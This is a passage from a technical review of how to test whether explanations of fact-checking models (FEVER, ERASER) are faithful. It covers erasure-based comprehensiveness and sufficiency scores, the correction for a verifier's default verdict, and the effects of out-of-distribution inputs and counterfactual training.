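DeYoung and colleagues also tested models in which one network selects text from the document and another predicts the verdict from that selection. They reported no erasure scores for these models, which they regard as inherently faithful because the design reveals which text the predicting network used. They measured only how well the models predicted verdicts and how much the selected text overlapped with human rationales. Token F1, a measure of this overlap, combines precision and recall over individual tokens and is 1 when the selected text matches the human rationale exactly.

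| Model | Verdict F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained together, without human rationales | 0.718 | 0.000 |
| Networks trained together, with human rationales | 0.719 | 0.234 |
| Networks trained separately, older architecture | 0.691 | 0.523 |
| Networks trained separately, both BERT | 0.877 | 0.812 |

The exemption is reasonable for sufficiency. The predicting network receives only the rationale, so running it on the rationale alone changes nothing, and the score is zero by design. The design doesn't determine the comprehensiveness score, however. If the selecting network picks "It opened to traffic in 1931" and a tester deletes that sentence, the network may pick the plaque sentence instead, and the verdict may stay the same.

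In fact-checking, the predicting network also needs the claim, so it can ignore the selected text and judge from the claim alone. The exemption doesn't account for this, since the design shows only which text the network received and not whether the network used it.

The top two rows of the table suggest that this may have happened. The model trained without human rationales selected essentially none of the text that people had marked, but its verdicts were as good as those of the model trained to select it. If the selected text had mattered much, training the model to choose better text should have improved its verdicts. The comparison isn't conclusive, because even the model trained with human rationales selected text poorly, with a token F1 of 0.234. DeYoung and colleagues didn't run the test that could have settled the question, which was to delete the selected text, keep the claim and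 run the predicting network again.

They add in a footnote that the exemption assumes the two networks are independent. That assumption is doubtful when the networks train together, because the selecting network can learn to encode a verdict in the words it selects, as Yu and colleagues warned. It is more plausible when the networks train separately, since the selecting network then learns only from human rationales. Even then, the predicting network could rely on the claim.

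### Later work that measures only agreement

Later models improved on both columns of that table, but their papers often reported no erasure scores. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a model that judges the claim against each sentence separately and returns the most confident result, with that sentence as the rationale. Without training on human rationales, it reached a verdict F1 of 90.1% and a token F1 of 73.7%. With such training, the figures were 90.7% and 85.1%. The model pairs each verdict with a sentence, but the claim alone could still have determined the verdict.

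In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2021) trained a text-generating model to write a verdict followed by the numbers of the sentences that justify it. Their best version reached 94.4% accuracy and a token F1 of 88.0%. They write that comprehensiveness and sufficiency "do not apply", because their aim is to give users evidence for a prediction. That aim is legitimate, but it means the scores shouldn't be taken as evidence of faithfulness. A tester could still delete the cited sentences and run the model again.

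One comparison shows how loosely the model's citations and verdicts are connected. Token F1 rose from 70.7% to 83.4% when the model cited its evidence sentences by number instead of writing out their text, but accuracy stayed at 92.9%. The model also writes the verdict first, so the citations that follow can't have influenced it.

### Later erasure scores

Atanasova and colleagues ran an erasure test on ERASER's FEVER. Their model predicts a verdict and selects evidence sentences at the same time. They measured how often the verdict stayed the same when the model received only the selected sentences, and when it received only the others. They then trained a second version with a reward for keeping its verdict on the selected sentences and changing it on the rest.

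| Training | Same verdict on selected sentences only | Same verdict on the other sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| With the added reward | 97.4% | 83.6% |

Under standard training, the sentences the model selected preserved the verdict no better than those it did not select. Yet they closely matched the sentences that people had marked, with an F1, the usual measure of agreement, of 93.9%. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the documents contain several adequate pieces of evidence, or that the model had learned misleading patterns. Their claim-only test makes the second explanation credible.

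The reward raised the first figure by 12.3 points but lowered the second by only 1.5, so the model still rarely needed the sentences it selected. Agreement with people fell slightly, to 93.3%. Atanasova and colleagues expected the erasure results to improve because they had trained the model to improve them. Such an improvement is weak evidence of a better explanation, and Hsia and colleagues later showed that ERASER's scores can be deliberately inflated.

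Two studies from the same research group restored the third verdict. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) asked annotators to link phrases in the claim to phrases in the evidence, for example where one contradicts the other. The annotations covered 3,206 FEVER claims and 3,865 pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers then erased the linked phrases and measured the loss of confidence per erased token in six BERT and RoBERTa models.

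The results depended on phrase length. For refuted FEVER claims, short contradicting phrases, usually one or two words, had the highest comprehensiveness of any type. Longer contradicting phrases scored 0.045 per token, below the 0.080 for a comparison in which one of the two phrases was chosen at random. Ray Choudhury and colleagues think the longer phrases contain too many irrelevant words. The score is also divided by the number of tokens, so every extra word lowers it even when the phrase includes the word that decided the verdict.

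*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases, again on FEVER and SNLI. Sun and colleagues erased the same number of tokens for each type and counted how often the verdict changed. On sufficiency for FEVER, both types of pairs did little or no better than random selection, which they attribute to the dataset's longer texts. Single tokens beat random selection throughout.

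Among the single-token methods, attention had the best comprehensiveness for BERT, whereas in 2020 it had scored at chance level. It did better than Shapley values, which, like LIME, are calculated by removing tokens, so such methods don't always score best on erasure tests. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why attention improved. Sun and colleagues used BERT without an LSTM, took the weights from the most important part of its last layer, replaced erased tokens with masks, and gave the model selected evidence sentences instead of a whole document.

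Agreement with people again differed from the erasure results. For BERT on FEVER, all three single-token methods scored between 57% and 61% on agreement, below the 63% for random selection, although all three had beaten random selection on both erasure scores.

Both studies erase words from the claim as well as the evidence, so a high comprehensiveness score in either doesn't show that the verifier used the evidence.

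## Why do evidence sentences marked by people often score badly?

FEVER's annotators marked sentences that should be enough for a person to reach the verdict, but these sentences often do badly on erasure tests. Carton and colleagues scored human rationales from six datasets as if an attribution method had produced them, and many got poor scores on comprehensiveness, sufficiency or both. This is a problem for anyone who uses human rationales as the answer key for explanations, because a highlight that matched the key exactly could still fail the erasure test.

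### Six datasets and four kinds of model

| Dataset | Question for the model | Average words | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does this Wikipedia comment contain a personal attack? | 52 | 19.1% |
| SST | Is this snippet of a film review positive? | 19 | 34.6% |
| Movie | Is this whole film review positive? | 774 | 11.3% |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage correct? | 322 | 22.9% |
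| FEVER | Does this document support or refute the claim? | 321 | 24.0% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 21 | 25.2% |

The researchers trained logistic regression, random forest, LSTM and RoBERTa models on each dataset. They erased tokens by deleting them without putting anything in their place.

RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets human rationales had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Their comprehensiveness was better for RoBERTa, at between 0.3 and 0.5, than for the two older methods, where it was very low.

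Part of the explanation is that a model's confidence can't drop as far when it starts low. On SST, logistic regression often gave its chosen label a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7, so even a useless rationale could get a fairly good sufficiency score.

Incomplete marking doesn't explain the whole pattern either. The people who annotated the full film reviews weren't told to mark every reason for the label, and they marked the smallest share of the text. Yet their rationales had the second-highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa.

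### Three causes of a bad score

Carton and colleagues give four examples, shown here with sufficiency converted so that lower is better.

| Text | What people marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" | The release date, without the album's title | 0.224 | 0.995 |
| WikiAttack: a comment with two insults | One of the insults | 0.001 | 0.000 |
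| e-SNLI: a man "sits" on a couch; the man is "laying down" on it | "sits" and "laying" | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| WikiAttack: "makes sense. have a good one." | Nothing | 0.000 | 0.029 |

In the first two rows, the annotation is incomplete. When the first insult was removed, the second was enough for the model to keep its verdict. The text given to the FEVER verifier did not include the album's title.

The missing title doesn't fully account for the FEVER score, though. A sufficiency of 0.995 means that the verifier's confidence in its original verdict fell to 0.005 at most. With only two verdicts available, it must have given the opposite one a probability of at least 0.995. But a sentence giving a release date in 1997 doesn't contradict the claim, even if it refers to the album only as "it". The score therefore reflects both the annotators' omission of the title and an error by the verifier that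 no careful reader would make.

Carton and colleagues describe a similar case in their 2021 follow-up. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. Pictures. The document mentions an agreement to make films with Warner Bros. and then reports that Legendary has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The human rationale omits the Wanda Group. One of the researchers' models included that information in its rationale but still returned "supported", so completing the human rationale would not have been enough to correct this verdict.

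The e-SNLI example illustrates a second cause, which is that the model has learned a different rule from the one people use. "Sits" and "laying" are all a person needs to see the contradiction. RoBERTa lost nearly all its confidence both when it received only those words and when it received everything except them. Carton and colleagues conclude that it hadn't learned the expected rule. It may instead have learned the rule but been unable to apply it to two words on their own, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

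The polite comment in the last row shows a third cause. People marked nothing because the comment contained no attack, and "no attack" is also the model's default label, which it returns when given an empty text. An empty rationale therefore gets nearly perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, even though neither the annotators nor the model made a mistake.

### What a verifier returns without evidence

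A fact-checking verifier also has a default verdict, which it returns for a claim with no evidence. On FEVER, this default is often correct. A BERT model that Schuster and colleagues trained on claims alone reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for the leading evidence-based system at the time and 52.1% for an older one.

BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, so it could have already known some of the facts. To estimate how much such knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of an older model on the claims. The version that started with word representations learned from other text reached 57.3% accuracy, and the version that started with random ones reached 54.1%. The second result is still about 21 points above the 33.3% that comes from always guessing one verdict, so most of the advantage seems to come from how FEVER's claims are worded.

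Negation is the best-known clue, but there are also clues for "supported". In the training data, 90% of the occurrences of "yet to" are in refuted claims, and 90% of those of "least one", as in "at least one", are in supported claims. So the default verdict can differ from claim to claim.

The training data also has more supported claims (80,035) than refuted ones (29,775). Excluding claims labelled "not enough information", 73% are supported, while the development set has equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. A verifier that has learned the training proportions may therefore favour "supported" when its input doesn't point to either verdict.

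Other datasets can push the default toward "refuted". In the sample of 100 real-world AVeriTeC claims used in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), always answering "refuted" would be right 66% of the time. A tester should measure each verifier's default rather than assume it matches FEVER's.

In the extreme case, a model returns the same verdict for almost every input, so deleting the rationale rarely changes the verdict, whoever chose it. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that three small open language models had near-random accuracy on two-verdict FEVER until the researchers trained them on the task. They suggest that low accuracy and collapsed predictions may explain why earlier erasure studies of language models were inconclusive.

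### Correcting for the default

Comprehensiveness scores are limited when the model already favors the verdict without seeing any evidence. If a verifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.95 with all the evidence and 0.60 with the claim alone, even a human rationale that contains everything relevant will score only about 0.35, unless the remaining sentences count against the verdict.

The verifier's default confidence makes sufficiency look better than it should. If the verifier ignores an irrelevant highlighted sentence, its confidence falls to 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.35, where lower is better. For a claim where the verifier's confidence without evidence is 0.10, an equally irrelevant sentence would score 0.85.

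Carton and colleagues correct for this by running the model on an empty input. They call the resulting loss of confidence the *null difference*. In the notation used earlier, with ∅ for the empty input:

null difference = m(x)ⱼ − m(∅)ⱼ

They then express both scores as a share of that loss:

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = sufficiency / null difference

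The second formula keeps the convention that lower is better. Carton and colleagues instead define normalised sufficiency as (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀), where S is 1 minus the loss of confidence on the rationale and S₀ is 1 minus the null difference. This equals 1 minus the ratio above, so higher is better in their charts. They count a negative loss as zero and limit normalised scores to between 0 and 1.

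Here is the calculation for two invented claims. The verifier starts at 0.95 for both.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with no evidence | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Confidence with the rationale deleted | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Null difference | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Raw comprehensiveness | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For both claims, deleting the rationale removes about 71% of the confidence that the evidence had added. Claim B has a much better raw score because the evidence as a whole added more confidence for claim B than for claim A.

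### Supported and refuted claims

On FEVER, Carton and colleagues found that deleting the human rationale lowered RoBERTa's confidence more for refuted claims than for supported ones, although the rationales were similar in length. They considered two explanations. Refuting evidence might be harder to replace, because a document may support a claim in several places but contradict it in only one. Or the model might predict "supported" by default, so that losing the evidence has less effect on supported claims.

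After normalisation, the two classes scored about the same, so the researchers attributed the gap to the model's default. The raw gap is still real, because a verifier that returns "supported" by default depends less on the evidence when it gives that verdict. The raw score measures how much the rationale changed the verdict, while the normalised score measures the rationale's share of the evidence's total effect. The normalised score is therefore the better guide to whether people marked the right sentences.

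Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues found a similar asymmetry by another method in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking* (2026). They tested verifiers on FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER with more complex claims and evidence from tables as well as text. They kept the claim fixed, varied which pieces of evidence the verifier received, and used LIME and a related method, SHAP, to divide the verifier's output into a contribution from each piece and a remainder.

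When RoBERTa had two possible verdicts, its "refuted" verdicts came mostly from the useful evidence. For "supported" verdicts, only the remainder was typically far from zero. The researchers suggest that the model may return "supported" when it finds nothing to refute the claim. This method can't test that directly, because the remainder combines the effect of the claim's wording with any general preference for one verdict.

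### Should the empty input include the claim?

Carton and colleagues treat FEVER's claim as part of the human rationale, so their empty input contains neither the claim nor the evidence. The verifier's output on this input is therefore the same for every claim. It shows any general bias toward "supported", but not how the words "did not" in a claim would affect the output.

Consider a verifier that gives "refuted" a probability of 0.95 for a claim containing "did not" when it has all the evidence, 0.80 when it has the claim alone, and 0.30 when it has nothing. Suppose the highlighted sentence is irrelevant, so the verifier stays at 0.80 when it receives the claim and that sentence. Sufficiency is 0.15. The normalised score depends on which baseline the tester uses:

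| Baseline | Null difference | Normalised sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No claim and no evidence | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Claim without evidence | 0.15 | 1.00 |

If the baseline leaves out the claim, an irrelevant sentence gets credit for what the claim contributed. A test of whether a verifier used its evidence should therefore keep the claim in the baseline, so that the irrelevant sentence gets the worst possible score. The published normalised scores for FEVER leave the claim out, so they correct for the verifier's general preference but not for clues in individual claims.

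### When normalisation fails

Dividing by the null difference can be misleading when that difference is close to zero. Suppose a verifier's confidence is 0.950 with all the evidence, 0.940 with none and 0.942 with the rationale deleted. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.008 / 0.010, or 0.80, which is a very high score for a verifier that barely used the evidence. If its confidence is the same or higher without evidence, the null difference is zero after clipping and the ratio is undefined.

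Carton and colleagues encountered this problem with logistic regression on SST. The model was rarely confident, so its null differences were small and the human rationales got very high normalised scores. For a fact-checker, a small null difference is itself important, because it means the verdict hardly depends on the evidence. Testers should report it next to the normalised score and perhaps leave claims with small null differences out of the average.

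The correction also assumes that the model's output on an empty input is meaningful. A verifier trained only on claims with evidence may respond arbitrarily to a claim without any. Adding "not enough information" claims to the training data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* describes the usual procedure for FEVER, which pairs these claims with random sentences from a closely related Wikipedia page. The verifier learns to recognize irrelevant evidence, but it still isn't trained on claims without evidence.

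Researchers also disagree about what counts as an empty input. Carton and colleagues delete the tokens, while *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) uses the same normalisation with a sequence of zeros. For the same rationale and verifier, a raw comprehensiveness of 0.30 would become a normalised score of 0.86 if one method gave a null difference of 0.35, and 0.46 if the other gave 0.65.

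Dividing by the null difference corrects only for the default, even when the null difference is reliable. Edin and colleagues show the effects of redundancy with toy models that all output 1 when every input is present and 0 when none is. The models' null difference is always 1, so dividing by it leaves the scores unchanged, even though their best possible scores are very different.

Edin and colleagues instead search for the highest and lowest scores that any ordering of the tokens could achieve for a given model and text. They then convert the actual score to a position between those limits:

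normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In tests on real models, the highest possible score on the same dataset averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be very good for the first model and poor for the second.

This approach handles redundancy as well as the default, but it needs far more computation. Trying every ordering is practical only for very short texts, so for longer ones the researchers build orderings one token at a time and keep only the most promising. If they kept five at each step, an average FEVER document of 327 tokens would require about half a million runs of the verifier for each claim. The null difference requires one more run. Edin and colleagues did not test their method on a fact-checking dataset.

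### Did people mark too much or too little?

Normalised scores don't reveal whether a rationale contains padding. To find out, Carton and colleagues use the random-removal test described earlier and plot both normalised scores as *fidelity curves*. The six datasets gave these results:

| Sufficiency worsens | Comprehensiveness falls | Interpretation | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Quickly | The rationale is brief | FEVER |
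| Slowly | Quickly | Its parts are redundant | Movie, SST, WikiAttack |
| Quickly | Slowly | Its parts depend on each other | e-SNLI, mostly MultiRC |
| Slowly | Slowly | Much of it is irrelevant | None |

FEVER and MultiRC have documents and rationales of similar length, so the difference between them is informative. MultiRC's questions are designed to need two to four sentences of evidence, while a FEVER rationale in this data is a single continuous passage. MultiRC's rationales plausibly have more parts that depend on each other.

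However, FEVER's comprehensiveness curve may have another cause. The claim is part of the rationale, so at the start of the curve, the text left after erasing the rationale has no claim to check. As words are removed from the rationale, parts of the claim return to that text, and the verifier may be able to recover its verdict. Comprehensiveness would then fall quickly even if the evidence had no redundancy.

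The follow-up by Carton and colleagues measured accuracy instead of confidence, and removed or added words. On MultiRC, BERT did better with the human rationale than with the full text until about 40% of the rationale was missing. Adding irrelevant words did much less harm than removing the same number of relevant ones. On FEVER, the rationale had to keep more than 90% of its words for BERT to be as accurate as it was with the full text. This fits the view that FEVER's rationales are brief, although even the complete rationale had hardly any advantage over the full text.

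### The same rationale at different stages of training

Carton and colleagues also scored the human rationales repeatedly while RoBERTa was training. Accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but the normalised scores kept rising and falling, including sufficiency on FEVER. The LSTM behaved similarly. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different times.

The human rationales were identical, so these changes can only have come from the model. The same evidence sentences can score differently with two equally accurate verifiers. Carton and colleagues warn that the variation, though mostly modest, could decide a close comparison between two models or two explanation methods. Anyone making such a comparison should repeat it across several training runs, or at least at several points in one run.

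### Accuracy on human rationales alone

A poor erasure score would be more worrying if the marked sentences also led the model to wrong verdicts. The follow-up reports how accurate BERT was with the full text and with only the human rationale:

| Dataset | Full text | Human rationale alone |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |

On MultiRC, keeping only the rationale helped, probably because this removed text that distracted the model. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by almost 16 points. On FEVER, BERT lost less than one point even though most of the document had been removed.

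The 2020 study also trained RoBERTa on human rationales alone, so that short inputs would resemble its training data. On four of the six datasets, at least one of the two rationale-only tests produced higher accuracy than the full text. Based on accuracy, Carton and colleagues rate the human rationales as good for three datasets, including FEVER, poor for WikiAttack and SST, and in between for e-SNLI.

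In the experiment by Atanasova and colleagues, a BERT verifier reached 75.7% accuracy on the two-verdict version of FEVER from the claim alone. Together with the earlier FEVER result, this suggests that evidence adds roughly 14 points of accuracy and that the marked sentences supply nearly all of that gain, though the two studies trained their models differently. On average, then, FEVER's annotators seem to have chosen sentences that verifiers can use. When those sentences get a low comprehensiveness score, the tester should check the verifier's default verdict and the rest of the document before blaming the annotators.

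## What happens when the shortened evidence is unlike anything the model has seen?

An erasure test can leave a verifier with a claim and fifteen scattered words, or with a page missing a tenth of its text. If the verifier was trained on whole documents, either input is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike its training data. The verifier will still assign a probability to every verdict, but those probabilities may have little to do with the evidence the tester removed.

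### Missing evidence or a strange input?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues made the best-known version of this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Models are trained on the assumption that the data they are used on will be the same kind as their training data, and erasing part of an input breaks that assumption. As Bastings and Filippova also note, a fall in performance may then come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

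Their main evidence comes from ResNet-50, a network that correctly labels 76.68% of photos from the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each photo's pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on photos with the same damage, reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held plenty of information. The original network therefore seems to have failed mostly because it had never seen such pictures.

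Hase and colleagues don't accept this argument as it stands. They reply that, for one trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because the prediction changed when the tester replaced some features. They add that asking what the model would have done if the damaged input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

An artificial dataset in Hooker and colleagues' paper supports this reply, although they use it to make the opposite point. It has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. Erasing the 12 uninformative features first quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, which made a useless ranking look good. But all 16 features share a strong source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the other four. A model that does this depends on all 16. The drop in accuracy therefore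 correctly shows what the model needs, which is what faithfulness concerns, even though the ranking is wrong about where the information is.

The reply shows that the edit caused the drop, but the edit both removes a sentence and creates a gap. Suppose that erasing "It opened to traffic in 1931" lowers a verifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.40, and that erasing an equally long sentence about the bridge's deck lowers it to 0.50. The first erasure caused the whole drop of 0.55, but erasing an irrelevant sentence also causes a drop of 0.45, so little of the effect is specific to the opening date. Hooker and colleagues' question therefore makes sense even for a single model, and a comparison with irrelevant text partly answers it.

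### Scores that depend on the luck of training

Hase and colleagues think the use of unfamiliar inputs is a problem for a different reason. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who see a highlight expect it to show how the model has learned to treat those words as evidence.
2. Training data shape a model's response to familiar inputs, but they leave its response to unfamiliar ones largely open.
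3. That response then depends on things such as the random numbers at the start of training, the order of the examples and the designer's choice of settings.
4. Erasure tests use unfamiliar inputs, so their scores partly measure these accidents, which readers don't expect.

They call such scores *socially misaligned*, a term Jacovi and Goldberg introduced for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

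Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Testing an explanation means replacing the word with a mask token, BERT's standard placeholder for a hidden word. Every score then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, but no training example contained one. Suppose two training runs both give "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.70 and the other 0.20. Comprehensiveness is 0.28 in the first run and 0.78 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

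There is good evidence that models respond badly to such inputs. When every token is masked, the best a model can do is guess the most common label. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that models with ordinary training did worse than that. Models can also be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a classifier of handwritten digits that was 91% confident about an image of random noise. They propose giving a damaged image less weight in the explanation the less it resembles the training data.

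The argument is weaker on what people expect, because Hase and colleagues offer their first step only as a suggestion and cite no survey of readers to support it. It also isn't always a fault if a score changes with the random start of training. Two runs produce two models, and if one relies on a date and the other on a place name, a faithful score should differ between them. The change is a fault only when the models treat real evidence alike but handle damaged text differently.

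### Five ways to leave a gap

How strange an erased input looks depends on the *replacement function*, the rule for what replaces the missing tokens. Hase and colleagues compared five. The table shows what each does when a tester erases "1931" from "It opened to traffic in 1931".

| Replacement function | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Slicing out | "It opened to traffic in", as a shorter text |
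| Mask token | The sentence with a placeholder where "1931" stood |
| Zero vector | The sentence with a row of zeros as the internal representation of "1931" |
| Attention mask | The sentence with an instruction to the network's attention layers to ignore that position |
| Marginalising | Several versions with plausible words in the gap, whose predictions the tester averages |

DeYoung and colleagues used slicing out. Unlike that method, the attention mask keeps the remaining words' original position numbers.

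To compare the functions, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (film-review snippets). They then erased a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Because every function removed the same tokens, the researchers attributed any difference in accuracy to how much the replacement differed from what the model had seen in training.

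The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two led the third-best function by a maximum of 1.61 to 5.48 points, depending on the model and dataset. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. BERT was originally trained to fill in mask tokens, which may be why it handles them fairly well.

Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best function, which is surprising because it is the only one that produces complete sentences. But the comparison was unfair to it. For the other functions, Hase and colleagues erased ten random sets of tokens from each text and took the majority prediction. They used only one set for marginalising because it is more than ten times slower, and a single prediction will usually be less accurate than a majority of ten.

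In fact-checking, marginalising can also replace supporting evidence with text that contradicts the claim. If the model that fills the gap generates "It opened to traffic in 1928", the verifier's confidence in "supported" should fall a long way, but because of the contradiction rather than the missing evidence.

The model being tested can also limit the choice of function. Edin and colleagues followed the advice to use mask tokens, but GPT-2, an early text-generating model, has none, so they had to use its end-of-sequence token instead. Most current language models were built the same way as GPT-2.

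### Training on damaged text

Hase and colleagues found that changing the training helped much more than choosing a better replacement function. Their method, *counterfactual training*, makes erased inputs familiar by adding these steps to ordinary training:

1. Take a batch of training examples and make a copy of each one.
2. For each copy, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
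3. Choose which tokens to keep at random, and erase the rest with the replacement function that the test will use. In fact-checking, leave the claim intact.
4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
5. Train on the originals and the copies together, which doubles the batch.

They erase random tokens because a real explanation can take up to 1,000 runs of the model, too many to repeat for each training example. In limited trials they used real explanations, for instance only in the last round of training. This still took a lot of computation, the explanations changed as the model changed, and the erasure scores sometimes stayed close to those of ordinary models.

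On SNLI, counterfactual training raised BERT's accuracy on erased inputs by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between replacement functions. It lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but not on FEVER, where accuracy was 89.66% before and 89.72% after. The masked training in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* had a similar effect. Those models performed as well as before on complete texts and no longer did worse on fully masked ones than always predicting the most common label would, though they needed about twice as much training.

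However, the training inputs don't quite match the test inputs. Every erased training copy keeps half of its tokens or fewer, which suits sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the tester keeps 95%, 90%, 80% or 50% of the tokens, and only the 50% level occurs in training. A verifier trained on complete texts and badly damaged ones will probably still handle slightly damaged ones.

The more serious problem is that shortened training copies keep their original labels. Suppose a training copy of the Tarn Bridge example omits the year. The remaining text no longer supports the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, but the label is still "supported". Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label by arguing that a good model would learn to account for the missing evidence and make a calibrated guess from what remains.

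On FEVER, though, the claim itself is often the best remaining clue. An erased copy keeps 21% of the evidence tokens on average, so when a single word determines the label, that word will be missing from about four copies in five. The model can still reduce its errors on those copies by learning that claims containing "did not" are usually refuted. Counterfactual training may therefore encourage the shortcut that erasure tests are meant to expose. Giving copies without the deciding evidence a different label, such as "not enough information", would discourage the shortcut. Some researchers train language models to abstain in this way, but the ERASER version of FEVER has no such label.

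### The effect on FEVER scores

Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT verifiers on FEVER in the ordinary way and ten with counterfactual training, then tested them on 500 claims. They erased only evidence, using the attention mask.

They compared attribution methods such as LIME with search methods, which try many sets of tokens and keep the set with the best erasure score. Random search draws the sets at random. Parallel local search, which they introduced, starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps kept tokens for erased ones, accepting a swap only if it improves the score. The scores below are percentages.

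| Method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 17.81 | 13.69 | 9.72 | 4.99 |
| LIME | 33.86 | 22.06 | −0.24 | 0.39 |
| Random search | 32.47 | 18.84 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| Parallel local search | 37.72 | 24.07 | −2.04 | −3.66 |

Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, fell for all six methods in the study, by about a third for LIME and slightly more for parallel local search. Sufficiency, where lower is better, changed little for LIME and improved for parallel local search.

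Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs inflate the scores of ordinary models. They argue that when a model responds erratically to damaged text, it is easier to find a set of tokens that pushes its confidence to 0 or 1. Their SNLI results fit this well. Before counterfactual training, parallel local search could find a few words that made the model as confident as the whole text did, giving a sufficiency score of −1.65. After the training it no longer could, and the score worsened to 14.16.

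On FEVER, by contrast, sufficiency hardly changed. It should have worsened if these verifiers had also become less certain about fragments. A verifier that relies more on the claim would produce this combination of scores, because it stays confident whichever part of the evidence is missing. So would a verifier that has learned to use any adequate piece of evidence that remains. Accuracy can't rule out either explanation, since BERT can get most of these verdicts right from the claim alone.

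Four of the study's six datasets, including FEVER, pair a document with a claim or question that the researchers never erased. The table gives comprehensiveness for parallel local search.

| Dataset | Text never erased | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 87.95 | 86.18 | 2% |
| SST-2 | None | 56.28 | 49.25 | 12% |
| Evidence Inference | Question | 56.31 | 38.71 | 31% |
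| MultiRC | Question | 39.95 | 26.96 | 33% |
| BoolQ | Question | 72.78 | 47.80 | 34% |
| FEVER | Claim | 37.72 | 24.07 | 36% |

The large drops all occur in the four datasets where the model always has a claim or question to rely on. We would expect this if counterfactual training taught the models to rely more on the claim or question. But these datasets also have by far the longest texts, which contain more spare evidence and give a search more sets of tokens to exploit. The table therefore isn't enough to establish the cause.

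Edin and colleagues found that attainable scores differ between models, which is another reason not to compare the two kinds of training. They say the scores differ even between models that differ only in the random start of training, and they list Hase and colleagues' paper among eleven studies whose comparisons between models may mislead. In their own tests, correcting for the attainable range often changed which model scored best but rarely changed the order of attribution methods within one model. It is therefore safer to compare methods within a column of the FEVER table than to compare scores across columns.

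Parallel local search looks for the best score directly, so its result roughly indicates the attainable maximum. LIME's comprehensiveness is 90% of the search's score with ordinary training and 92% with counterfactual training, so LIME did about equally well in both cases. The fall from 33.86 to 22.06 is therefore due almost entirely to the verifiers rather than to LIME.

The results also don't show directly that counterfactual training made the scores depend less on luck, because Hase and colleagues' confidence intervals combine differences between the ten training runs with differences between claims. For LIME's comprehensiveness on FEVER, the margin of error is about a tenth of the score under both kinds of training. For sufficiency, the margins grew with counterfactual training for six of the eight methods.

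To find out why comprehensiveness fell, a tester could run both kinds of verifier on the claim alone. The tester could also run them on intact text, such as the reversed-fact pairs by Schuster and colleagues. If the verifiers with counterfactual training did worse on those pairs, they would be relying less on the evidence. If both kinds did equally well, Hase and colleagues' explanation would look stronger.

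### Why random search does so well

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME, the best attribution method in the study, did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

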